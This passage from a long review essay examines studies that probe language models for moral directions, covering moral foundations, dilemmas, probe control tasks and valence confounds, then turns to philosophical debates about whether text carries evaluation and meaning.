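and each difference has a squared length of 2, so the cosine is 1/2. Two unrelated concepts appear to have a lot in common because both differences contain −b.

This weakens the study's own replication, which used 30 of the psychologists' original scenarios with OLMo-2 7B. The mean cosine was between 0.42 and 0.62, but an overlap of that size is not evidence of a shared moral component because the experiment used a common baseline. The replication also compared each foundation's direction in the scenarios with its direction in the matched sentences. The highest cosine was 0.21, for liberty, and the cosine for authority was only 0.07. These are above chance, but a component shared across foundations could produce them on its own. To show that the two care directions agree about care in particular, their cosine would have to be higher than the cosine between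 care in one dataset and, say, loyalty in the other.

The non-moral control is also limited, because tense, number and topic are unrelated to each other, while the foundations are all kinds of moral concern. A closer comparison would use six varieties of one non-moral subject, such as six kinds of illness, each with matched neutral sentences. Those directions would probably also overlap, because passages about any illness have something in common. So the figure of 0.013 shows that moral sentences share something that these six contrasts do not, but not what they share.

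Emotional tone could explain the result, since sentences about cruelty, cheating and betrayal are all more upsetting than sentences about addresses. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study cannot rule this out, and proposes a control that contrasts emotional but non-moral sentences with neutral ones. One such emotional sentence could be "The storm destroyed her garden." The existing control includes sentiment, but measures only its overlap with features like tense. Measuring the cosine between the sentiment direction and each of the six moral directions would be more useful and would require no new data.

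Yu and colleagues checked the tone of their scenarios using a program that scores sentences by their positive and negative words. The average scores ranged from −0.19 for authority to +0.21 for loyalty, with social norms at +0.01. They concluded that the five vectors are unlikely to reflect a shared shift towards negative language.

This check would miss errors in the scores and differences in emotional intensity. The loyalty scenarios describe disloyal acts, yet their average score was positive, which suggests that the program responded to words such as "friend" or "team" rather than to what happened to the friend. The scores also varied more within each foundation than within social norms, with standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.31 compared with 0.13. The moral scenarios therefore contained more emotional language, some of it positive and some negative. All five foundations could share a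 direction for emotional intensity even if their average tone is neutral.

### Which foundations lie close together

Neither 2026 study found the predicted split between care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. In OLMo-2 1B, the mean cosine similarity at a typical layer was 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them.

Reblitz-Richardson tested the difference by comparing the theory's grouping with every other way to divide six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions, including the theory's, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10 and the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80. The test is too weak to show that the grouping is absent, but the difference between the two means was at most 0.014 at every layer, so there is little sign of a strong effect either.

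Yu and colleagues tested 14 models and found that, overall, care and sanctity were each separate from the other foundations, while fairness, loyalty and authority grouped together. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the models. Loyalty and authority were so close in all 14 that the researchers call them a near-collapsed pair. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the separation between loyalty and authority was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority.

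The other two studies partly agree, as these mean cosines show. The tweet figures are cosines between tweets labelled with virtues, taken from the encoder trained with labels, while the OLMo-2 figures are cosines between probe directions, so the values can only be meaningfully compared within a column.

| Pair | Tweets, Park and colleagues | OLMo-2 1B, layer 7 | OLMo-2 1B, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
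| Care and fairness | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Fairness and authority | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Loyalty and authority | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Care and sanctity | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Fairness is closer to authority than to care in every column. A likely reason is that both fairness and authority often come up in writing about laws, courts, police and governments. People who demand equal treatment will mention many of the same institutions as people who demand obedience, even if the two groups disagree.

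Results differ on how closely sanctity is related to care. Yu and her co-authors found the two separate in most of the models they tested. Reblitz-Richardson calls care and sanctity the most consistent pair, because a clustering program grouped them at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. However, their cosine similarity is among the lower ones at both layers in the table. The two were close in the tweets, but Park and colleagues found that "god" was common in tweets about both, especially tweets about relief after Hurricane Sandy. The pairing seems to depend on the texts and the method.

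Yu and colleagues point out that surveys outside Western countries don't always find the two groups either. So not finding them in a model could mean that the model hasn't learned the structure of human morality, or that the theory describes that structure incorrectly.

### Moral dilemmas

Many moral problems involve more than one foundation. Reblitz-Richardson therefore had a language model write 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of pain, which sets care against authority. A probe for each of the 15 pairs learned to distinguish the dilemmas from matched neutral texts.

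If a model represents this dilemma as a combination of care and authority, the dilemma's direction should lie partly in the plane that the care and authority directions define. The study measured the share S of the dilemma direction's squared length that falls within the plane:

S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane‖²

S is 1 if the dilemma direction lies entirely in the plane and about 0.001 for a random direction. Because all moral directions overlap somewhat, a better baseline than a random direction is the planes of foundations that the dilemma does not involve. Averaged over all layers, S was 0.091 for the pair of foundations in the dilemma and 0.039 for foundations not in it. Dilemmas that shared one foundation also had more similar directions (a mean cosine of 0.273) than dilemmas that shared none (0.196).

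These differences are small but reliable, and also appeared in two other models from the same developer. They show that a text about both care and authority resembles texts about each one. A difference in subject could also explain this, since hospitals, patients and rules would appear in both kinds of text.

About nine tenths of each dilemma direction lies outside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the moral conflict itself, but that interpretation is more doubtful. The dilemmas are short stories, while the single-foundation texts are plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson attributes another result, that the dilemma directions formed their own cluster, to this difference in style. Style could also account for much of the remainder. Suitable controls would be stories without a conflict and stories about a conflict that isn't moral, such as a choice between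 two good jobs.

The two foundations contributed almost equally to the part within the plane. The study interprets this as evidence that the model has not settled on a judgment between the two claims. The contributions would also be equal if the probe detected words about both subjects. The probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral texts, and nobody asked the model what the nurse should have done.

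The original six directions did poorly at classifying the dilemma stories as moral or neutral. Accuracy was 61 per cent in OLMo-2 1B and 54 per cent in OLMo-2 7B, where guessing would give 50. But when each dilemma was compared with its own neutral text, the moral text scored higher more than 90 per cent of the time. The classifiers failed because stories have different scores overall, so the cutoff between moral and neutral was wrong for them. The verb scores in the Moral Choice Machine had a similar problem.

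### Separate directions and moral pluralism

Yu and colleagues relate their results to a debate in psychology. Pluralists, such as the developers of Moral Foundations Theory, think moral judgment has several distinct bases. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that it has only one, perceived harm. They say people condemn disloyalty or impurity because they believe someone will suffer from it. Yu and colleagues say that models separate moral content into several dimensions instead of ordering it by harm, and that this gives "computational support for pluralist frameworks".

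The method would find several directions even if Schein and Gray were right. Suppose a researcher collects reports of burns, falls, poisonings, drownings and car crashes, and gets a direction for each group by subtracting the average activation for uneventful reports from the group's average. Burns involve fire and drownings involve water, so the five directions will differ. New reports would project mostly onto the direction for their own group, and steering a model along the burns direction would probably make it rate fire safety as more important. Yet the events in all five groups are bad for the same reason, that people get hurt.

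Supporters of the harm theory agree that treason and cruelty are different subjects. The dispute is about why people judge them wrong, and directions built from labelled examples of each subject don't show the reason. The harm theory doesn't predict that models will be unable to tell the subjects apart, so these results don't count against it.

The choice of texts also made the foundations easier to separate. The instructions for writing scenarios about emotional harm excluded physical harm, threats, authority roles and conflicts between groups, which kept care apart from the other foundations. The Reddit test left out every post with more than one label. In ordinary life, one act can involve several foundations. A soldier who abandons his unit, for example, may be disloyal, disobedient and responsible for someone's death.

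A language model wrote about nine tenths of these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the sentence pairs and dilemmas in the other study, so the directions may partly reflect how language models typically depict betrayal or cruelty. Yu and her co-authors had 39 people rate original and generated scenarios for wrongness, and the averages were close, at 3.45 and 3.31 out of 5. The generated scenarios are therefore about as wrong as the originals, but they may still contain stock phrases or settings that make each category easy to recognise. The test on Reddit posts partly addresses this concern because people wrote the posts, but the separation in that test was modest.

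The study interprets its results inconsistently. Its conclusion treats the separation of the foundations as evidence about human morality, but its appendix attributes the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to how companies train their models, and warns against treating that closeness as evidence for or against the theory. If training can bring foundations closer for reasons unrelated to human psychology, it can also separate them. Loyalty and authority were also close in the base models, so post-training is at most part of the explanation.

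The overlap that Reblitz-Richardson found doesn't support the harm theory either. If the shared component were harm, the direction for care, which covers suffering and cruelty, should overlap most with the others. In the three layers for which the study reports every cosine, care has the lowest average overlap of the six foundations. This is only weak evidence against Schein and Gray's view, because the differences are small and their concept of harm is broader than the cruelty in the care sentences.

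A better experiment would use judgments of wrongness. Researchers could ask people how harmful and how wrong disloyal and impure acts are, and build a direction for perceived harm from acts that are neither disloyal nor impure. They could then steer a model to represent a harmless but disgusting act as more or less harmful, and check whether its rating of the act's wrongness changes. The harm theory predicts that the wrongness rating will rise and fall with perceived harm. If the rating stayed the same when perceived harm changed, but moved when researchers steered along a direction for disgust or impurity, the model's judgments would have more than one basis. Even then, the experiment would only describe what the model had learned from people's writing, and psychologists would need to run a comparable test on people before drawing conclusions about human morality.

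## What the studies share and where they differ

The studies described so far fall into five groups. They differ in what the researchers supplied, what they checked the results against and which other explanations they tested.

| Group | Text or model | Supplied by the researchers | Outside standard | Rival explanations tested | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-bad dimension | Web page counts, word embeddings, fixed vectors of language models | 14 to 50 anchor words, or ten pairs of opposites for each of 28 scales | Dictionary labels, people's ratings of words | Accidental overlap between directions, language, period | Moving word vectors changed a model's stated associations |
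| Association tests | Embeddings of web pages, news and old books | Lists of names, occupations and attribute words | Reaction times, census and labour statistics, surveys | Choice of words, vector length, name frequency | Deleting a gender direction left related information in place |
| Moral direction | Sentence encoders | Lists of verbs, ten question templates, one dimension | Yes-or-no answers, labelled pairs of behaviours | Choice of verbs, tuning on sentence pairs | Only a filter on another model's words |
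| Periods, languages and countries | Books by decade, Wikipedias, multilingual and newer models | Anchor words, survey questions, country names | Values surveys, anthropological data | Related languages and distance, in one study | Blocking a false custom, steering along value axes |
| Moral foundations | Activations of language models | Five or six categories, labelled scenarios or sentence pairs | Labelled posts, questionnaires | Social norms, sentence structure, topic | Steering and deletion, without random directions for comparison |

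In nearly every study, the researchers chose the contrast before they looked at the vectors. They could not choose how well the results would agree with ratings, surveys or statistics, so any agreement is evidence about the text or the model. The studies are weakest at ruling out rival explanations. Many did not control for topic or frequency, and none tested a moral direction on items selected so that the right act is often the unpleasant one.

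### What a probe can show

Reblitz-Richardson trained each moral probe on 64 sentences, and the model's activation for each sentence was a list of 2,048 numbers. Perfect accuracy on those 64 sentences would tell us nothing. To see why, write the activations as the rows of a table H. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, which is almost always true of so few points in so many dimensions, then the equation

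Hv = y

has a solution v for every possible list y of 64 labels, each +1 or −1. The direction v then sorts all the sentences correctly. There are 2^64 such lists, about 18 billion billion. One of them labels a sentence moral if it has an even number of letters, and a linear probe can fit that one too. In two dimensions, a straight line can divide three points in any way we like, provided they don't lie on one line. It can't always do so with four, for instance when opposite corners of a square share a label. In 2,048 dimensions, the limit rises from three points to 2,049.

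The training sentences also don't determine a single direction, because v can change in 1,984 dimensions without changing its score for any of them. Reblitz-Richardson checked how much the direction depends on the particular sentences by retraining each probe on 200 random resamples of its 32 pairs. The average cosine with the original direction was between 0.74 and 0.80 in the early layers and above 0.8 in nearly all cases in the later ones. Each resample contains almost two thirds of the original pairs, so probes trained on entirely new sentences would probably agree less. A simpler method, subtracting the average neutral activation from the average moral one, gave directions whose cosines with the probe directions were only 0.67 to 0.72. The angles between foundations are therefore less certain than the near-perfect accuracy suggests.

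Accuracy on held-out sentences is informative because the probe was not trained on them, but there were only 16 per foundation. A probe that classifies all 16 correctly could still have a true accuracy as low as 79 per cent, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval. Held-out sentences also usually share their style and vocabulary with the training sentences. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful requests were nearly perfect on examples from their own dataset but much worse on new datasets.

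Some of a probe's accuracy may come from memorising which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the steps for a probe that identifies parts of speech. The researcher first gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "walk" might become an adverb. The researcher then relabels the whole text with these tags, including the part reserved for testing. A probe can now do well only by remembering words, since grammar no longer helps. The measure is

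selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A moral version of Hewitt and Liang's control task would give each verb a random verdict, so that "steal" might always be labelled right and "thank" always wrong. If a probe reached 95 per cent accuracy on the real verdicts and 90 per cent on the random ones, it could owe nearly all of its success to memorizing verbs. In tests on parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which is a good reason to prefer them.

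High selectivity still does not establish that a representation encodes a moral concept, because a probe that detected only pleasantness would also do much better on real moral labels than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of models, nevertheless takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Low selectivity is ambiguous too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new method scored 74 per cent on the control task, although other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. The control task requires only the identity of each word, which the model's vectors already contain.

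A more recent version of the control shuffles labels in a way that preserves a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an activation from one step of a model's written reasoning would lead to success. Success was more common at early steps, so a probe could do well only by recognising the step. The researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same step, which kept each step's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

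In a study of morality, the researcher would shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among sentences on the same topic. If crime reports contain more wrong acts than gardening columns, they would still have more "wrong" labels after the shuffle. A probe that only recognises crime reports would therefore do equally well on the real and shuffled labels, while a probe that detects wrongness would do better on the real ones.

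### Information that a model has but does not use

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the shortcomings of probing. One is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y, and the model's answer depends only on x. A probe can recover y perfectly, even though setting y to zero would not change the model's answers.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, found a milder version of this gap in moral judgment. They tested 14 models on pairs of phrases that differ in a few words. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in prudence, beauty, the quality of evidence or manners, such as greeting or avoiding the host on arriving at a party. Five annotators confirmed which standard each pair involved. When the researchers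 asked the models, after a few examples, what a phrase was "a matter of", the models favoured the annotators' standard 81 to 92 per cent of the time, so the difference between morals and manners is present in the models.

To find out what the verdicts depend on, Liga and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. They gave a model the phrase about mocking the child, replaced one head's output with its output for the phrase about comforting the child, and measured how much the model's verdict shifted. An earlier search for moral components had identified ten heads per model. These heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in moral pairs as in pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

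The researchers also removed the direction that encoded the moral category from eight of the models, which weakened the moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of them. The models apparently encode the difference between morals and manners but make little use of it when they judge an act.

The study also shows how easily a search can find components that appear specific to morality. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral prompts than on neutral ones. But the neutral prompts also ended in different words and called for different answers. On average, the effect on moral pairs was 2.25 times the effect on neutral pairs, but only 1.03 times the effect on pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally".

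Sparse features, the directions that sparse autoencoders learn, were even more misleading. Liga and colleagues found 91 features in one layer that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones, but these features responded mostly to the word "morally". When the researchers replaced "morally" with "typically" at the end of the moral prompts, the features' average activation fell from 0.150 to 0.007. When they put "morally" at the end of the neutral prompts, the average rose from 0.001 to 0.096.

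### Morality or valence

All the studies of moral directions share another possible confound, since a direction that seems to measure morality may measure only valence. Morality and valence differ in some familiar cases. Surgery may be painful and still be the right thing to do. A thief may enjoy a holiday paid for with stolen money. Prison is unpleasant, but many people think that a violent robber deserves it. A valence direction should rank the holiday highest of the three, and a moral direction should rank it lowest. Most lists of test items contain few such cases and many like "greet friends" and "harm strangers", which both directions rank the same way.

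A correlation with moral judgments can't tell the two apart unless we also know how pleasant the items are. Let m stand for people's moral judgments, p for their ratings of pleasantness and s for the scores on a direction. The partial correlation estimates how closely s follows m once we allow for p:

r(s,m given p) = [r(s,m) − r(s,p)·r(m,p)] / √[(1 − r(s,p)²)(1 − r(m,p)²)]

The moral direction from Darmstadt had a correlation of 0.78 with students' answers. If those answers correlated with pleasantness at 0.85 (an invented figure) and the direction's scores correlated with it at 0.88, the partial correlation between the scores and the answers, controlling for pleasantness, would be only 0.13. The direction would then measure little besides pleasantness. If its scores instead correlated with pleasantness at 0.60, the partial correlation would be 0.64, and the direction would carry a good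 deal of moral information. The earlier comparisons with pleasantness don't supply these figures. The Darmstadt comparison used different items and took its pleasantness scores from word vectors, and Xie and colleagues report only one of the three correlations.

Partial correlations also correct too little when the pleasantness ratings are noisy. A better solution is to write items in which the two qualities vary independently. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) did this for morality and two other kinds of value, grammar and price. They described 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

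Some models confused grammar with morality. Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10. A second set of sentences placed the acts near objects of different prices, such as a cheap or an expensive watch. The same model's price estimates correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and at only 0.30 with the real price (on a logarithmic scale). Several other models distinguished grammar from morality, but morality still affected many models' price estimates.

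Cho and colleagues then computed a moral direction v of length 1 from separate sentences about good and bad acts. They reversed this part of each activation h while the model gave its ratings:

h′ = h − 2(h·v)v

Subtracting (h·v)v once would remove the moral component, and subtracting it twice reverses its sign. At the layer where this worked best, the correlation between estimated and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently.

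A direction built from good and bad deeds therefore affects nonmoral judgments too, as we would expect if it partly reflects good and bad in general. Grammar and price, however, hardly affected the moral ratings. This asymmetry could mean that models treat morality differently from other values. It could also reflect the choice of items, because saving a life and selling fake cancer medicine differ far more in value than a correct sentence and one with a few mistakes.

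When Cho and colleagues compared sentences of equal perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model, moral and grammatical ratings still had a correlation of 0.40, so improbable text doesn't fully explain the confusion. Models without post-training showed a similar overlap in their activations, so the overlap can arise without training on people's ratings of chatbot answers.

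Liga and colleagues came closer to testing valence by adding 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question. Without "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect in these pairs as in pairs about non-moral norms. With "morally", their share was about halfway between those for pairs about non-moral norms and pairs about things, such as good and bad harvests. The heads therefore respond to good and bad fortune as well as to good and bad behaviour.

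Together, these results make it likely that models reach moral verdicts largely through a general evaluation that includes valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is). The verdicts may also depend on other information, because one attention head can carry different information on different occasions, and neither study varied rightness and pleasantness independently. For example, comforting a child is both kinder and more pleasant than mocking one.

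### Patterns and conflicts

Moral judgments that communities share are easier to recover from text than differences between communities. Almost every method separates kindness from cruelty, but attempts to rank countries or languages by their values have been much less successful. One likely reason is that writers everywhere repeat the shared judgments, while a view specific to one country appears in only a small part of the text.

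Short phrases also seem to give better results than negated or complicated ones. The evidence for this is weaker, since it consists mainly of lists of mistakes and researchers' remarks about negation. A proper comparison would use the same acts with and without "not".

The studies seem to disagree about whether training on ordinary text is enough to produce a moral direction. Hämmerl and colleagues mostly failed to find one in encoders that had not been tuned on sentence pairs, while later studies found moral distinctions in language models without post-training. Much of this difference is probably because the later studies used labels, though the models also differ in size and type. In Liga and colleagues' study, post-training did not greatly change which heads mattered. Each head's share of the effect correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between the versions of a model before and after post-training,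 although the overall size of the effects fell by nearly half in two models.

Yu and colleagues concluded that models represent several distinct moral concerns, while Liga and colleagues found no separate mechanism for moral verdicts. Both conclusions can be right. Yu and colleagues subtracted the average for breaches of social norms, which cancels anything those breaches share with moral violations. If models use the same heads to evaluate theft and rudeness, the subtraction would remove much of the verdict and leave mainly the subject. The directions would then show which concern a text raises, while the heads would show how the model classifies an act as good or bad. The two studies have several models in common, so differences between models probably don't fully explain the contrast.

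The disagreement about whether care and sanctity lie close together is harder to resolve. Reblitz-Richardson found them paired and reports that they stayed paired when the neutral sentences were made differently, so those sentences probably didn't cause the pairing. But that study measured angles between directions, whereas Yu and colleagues measured distances between the scores of Reddit posts. Applying both methods to the same model would show whether the difference comes from the models or the methods.

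### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would begin with sentences that vary rightness and pleasantness within a single topic. In one set, a surgeon performs an operation that is either painless or painful, and that the patient has either agreed to or refused. Suppose that a direction gives the four sentences these invented scores:

| | Painless | Painful |
|---|---|---|
| Patient agreed | 0.9 | 0.5 |
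| Patient refused | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Consent raises the average by 0.8, from −0.1 to 0.7, and painless operations average 0.4 higher than painful ones, at 0.5 compared with 0.1, so this direction responds to both consent and pain. But being operated on against one's will is itself unpleasant, so part of the 0.8 may still be valence. To separate rightness from pleasantness, researchers would need one group to rate every sentence for rightness and another to rate it for pleasantness. They could then add sets about enjoyable thefts and deserved punishments until the two ratings were uncorrelated across the whole collection.

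The word "refused" may also have a low score of its own. A second set of sentences can correct for this by having a minister agree to or refuse a bribe, where refusing is right. Suppose a direction only adds up a score for each word. Let a be the score for "agreed to", r the score for "refused", and o and b the total scores for the remaining words in the operation and bribe sentences. The two right acts then total (o + a) + (b + r), and the two wrong acts total (o + r) + (b + a). These totals are equal for any word scores, so on average such a direction can't separate right from wrong. The design also controls for word frequency, because every word occurs equally often in right and wrong sentences. Researchers should also match the sentences for perplexity and include negated versions, such as a minister who did not refuse the bribe.

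To check whether a direction is specific to morality, researchers could fit one direction to differences in rightness and another to differences in pleasantness, then test both on new topics. They should choose the layer using a separate set of sentences, and compare the results with those from random directions and from labels shuffled within each topic. Finally, they would steer the model along each direction and ask it how wrong an act was and how unpleasant it was. A direction specific to morality should change the first answer but not the second. If both answers changed together, the direction would be closer to a general scale of good and bad.

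This experiment would show what a model represents, but not whether it learned evaluation or only co-occurrence from its training text. To test that, researchers could invent a custom, such as salting a neighbour's gate at midsummer, and train two copies of a model on different sets of texts about it. Writers would say that only fools condemn the custom in the first set and that only fools praise it in the second, with the same topic and number of mentions in both. A method that only counts nearby words would score the custom lower in the first set, because "condemn" occurs beside it, whereas a model that had learned the writers' evaluation would score it higher after training on that set.

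## Whether correlations among words can carry evaluation

Suppose the salted gate experiment succeeded, and the model scored the custom as its writers did even though the nearby words suggested the opposite score. A sceptic could still reply that the model had only found a subtler correlation. More data would not answer this objection, because the sceptic could say the same of anything a program learns from text. To judge the objection, we need an exact statement of the argument that text carries evaluation.

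### The argument in four steps

The studies rarely state the argument in full, but many of their conclusions rely on something like this:

1. A good-bad direction comes from how people use words.
2. It predicts people's judgments of words or acts that played no part in defining it.
3. The best explanation is that people's use of words follows their evaluations.
4. So text encodes evaluation.

There is good evidence that good-bad directions come from word use and predict people's judgments. The main reservations are that part of a direction may come from training on labels or ratings, and that the judgments these directions predict are mostly about pleasantness or goodness in general.

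Most of the difficulty lies in the claim about the best explanation. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend a more general version of it. They argue that text contains clues to how people's concepts relate because those concepts produced the text, just as the moon's movements contain clues to the gravity that produced them. They also point out that physicists can sometimes recover the shape of a many-dimensional system from measurements of one variable over time. Text may similarly be a record of thought in fewer dimensions, from which a program can recover some of the original structure.

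A match between scores and ratings supports an explanation only if rival explanations make the match less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher starts out thinking that evaluation and topic are equally likely to explain the scores. If evaluation would produce a match nine times in ten and topic six times in ten, a match raises the odds in favour of evaluation to only 1.5 to 1. A test using sentences on the same topic, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, could provide stronger evidence. If a direction that tracked evaluation would still pass nine times in ten, and one that tracked only topic would pass one time in ten, a pass would raise the odds from even to 9 to 1.

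Another rival explanation is that the correlations may reflect facts rather than evaluation. A medical handbook that never calls anything good or bad will still mention "cancer" near "death". People dislike death and rate "cancer" low, so a direction with "death" at its bad end will predict their ratings. The ratings match the handbook's wording because both depend on the facts about cancer. This explanation works less well where evaluation directly affects the choice of words, as when a writer chooses "but" in "simplistic but well received". The clearest test would compare communities that agree on the facts about something, such as gambling, but disagree about whether it is wrong. Researchers have recovered differences of that kind least reliably.

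Even if word use follows evaluation, the conclusion is ambiguous because "encodes" has more than one sense. Tree rings encode rainfall in the sense that someone who knows how trees grow can work out from them which years were wet, though the rings themselves aren't wet. In this sense, the conclusion follows from the other steps and amounts to the pattern claim. The stance claim, that a text or a model is itself for or against something, needs a further argument.

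### Form without meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the best-known case against finding meaning in text. They argue that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. The relation consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that someone can use e to convey. A model trained to predict text receives many examples of e but none of i, so in their view it has nothing from which to learn the relation.

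Bender and Koller's main illustration is a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar question.

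Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but many of them learn from more than text, so their success doesn't show what a system could learn from form alone. Bender and Koller's claim is also about understanding. In their thought experiment, A may find the octopus's reply useful even though the octopus meant nothing by it.

In the story, the octopus does best with praise. "Great job!" satisfies A because A assumes that whoever sent it admired the catapult. If A reported a theft, the octopus could reply "How awful!" just as successfully without disapproving of the theft, as it had praised the catapult without admiring it. This supports the distinction between the pattern and stance claims. The octopus has learned when B praises and when B condemns, and Bender and Koller accept that what it learned reflects the speakers' intentions.

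They exclude models trained on labelled sentence pairs from their argument, because the labels add information beyond form. On their account, the tuned encoders in which Hämmerl and colleagues found a moral direction may therefore have learned some meaning, though not from ordinary text alone.

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume rather than show that meaning requires a link to the world. The objection is fair, since the conclusion follows quite directly from their definition of meaning. Language-processing researchers are also divided. About half of those who answered a 2022 poll agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

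### Whether "only correlations" is an alternative

A simpler objection doesn't depend on any definition of meaning. Word vectors are built by compressing a table that contains only counts of how often words occur together, so they can't contain anything that isn't in those counts.

This is true, but it leaves open what the counts record. An election result is only a count of marks on paper, yet it records what voters wanted because they made the marks to express a choice. If a printing fault had made the marks, the same totals would be no evidence of what anyone wanted.

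If people tend to write "shameful" near "bribery" because they think bribery is shameful, the correlation between the words records their evaluation. If a random process happened to produce exactly the same text, every count and vector would be identical, but there would be no evaluation to record. The numbers alone therefore aren't enough to establish whether they record evaluation, because that also depends on how the text was produced.

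To challenge the pattern claim, a sceptic has to show that something specific, such as topic, frequency, shared facts or pleasantness, accounts for the correlations. Calling them "only correlations" doesn't provide an alternative explanation. That objection is more damaging to the stance claim, because a table of word co-occurrences has no attitude towards bribery.

### Meaning as use

Supporters of the stance claim can reply that opposing bribery is largely a matter of how one uses words, so a system that uses "bribery" correctly has at least part of the attitude. This reply draws on the later work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the source of the slogan that meaning is use. The slogan seems at first to favour word vectors, which summarise how people use words.

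Bender and Koller answer that "use" in the slogan means what people do with words in the world, to other people, rather than how words are distributed in a body of text. Wittgenstein's *Brown Book* supports them. *A Historical–Contextual Analysis of the Use of “Tapu”, “Utu” and “Muru”*, a study of the Māori New Testament and prayer book, opens with a passage from the book in which he wrote that whether we have translated a tribe's word correctly depends on its role "in the whole life of the tribe". That role includes the occasions on which people say the word and the emotions they show. A table of neighbouring words leaves out most of this, as it does Firth's context of situation.

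Piantadosi and Hill rely on the narrower idea of conceptual role, which holds that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. They point out that we can't define a postage stamp by its appearance, because a stamp could be made of glass or exist only online. Something is a postage stamp if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A model that has learned how "stamp", "payment", "letter" and "delivery" fit together therefore has part of the concept, even if it has never processed a picture of a stamp.

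This idea suits moral words better than words for physical objects, such as "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill give the example of "justice", which is meaningful although there is no object to point to. Someone who understands the word knows that unjust laws call for repeal, that victims of injustice deserve redress and that judges shouldn't take bribes. These are all relations between concepts, and people often express them in writing.

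But a moral concept is also related to things that aren't words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that even a theory based on inference must connect language to perception and to motivated action. The connection to action matters a great deal for "wrong". If a man says that lying is wrong but lies whenever it suits him and never feels guilty, we doubt that he means it, although his inferences may be flawless. A model can learn how people describe this connection from the many sentences about guilt and restraint in text, but showing that the model also has it would require evidence about what the model does.

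Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models capture some aspects of meaning. They treat reference and valence as optional parts of a concept's role, relevant to some concepts but not others. On this view, a model could capture much of the role of "bribery" and still lack the part that makes a person oppose it.

### Reference through a community

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give a different reply. They accept that meaning requires links to the world but deny that each speaker has to make them personally. A student named Luke might have read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false because Kurt Gödel gave the proof. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so he has referred to Peano even though his only substantive belief about him is wrong.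 If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not be referring to anyone.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's use of "Peano" refers to Peano, and the ants' doesn't, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano. Experts can also help fix what a word refers to. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to people who can. A language model's training text has the same sort of history, so its words may refer too, even though the model has never had contact with a mathematician or a tree.

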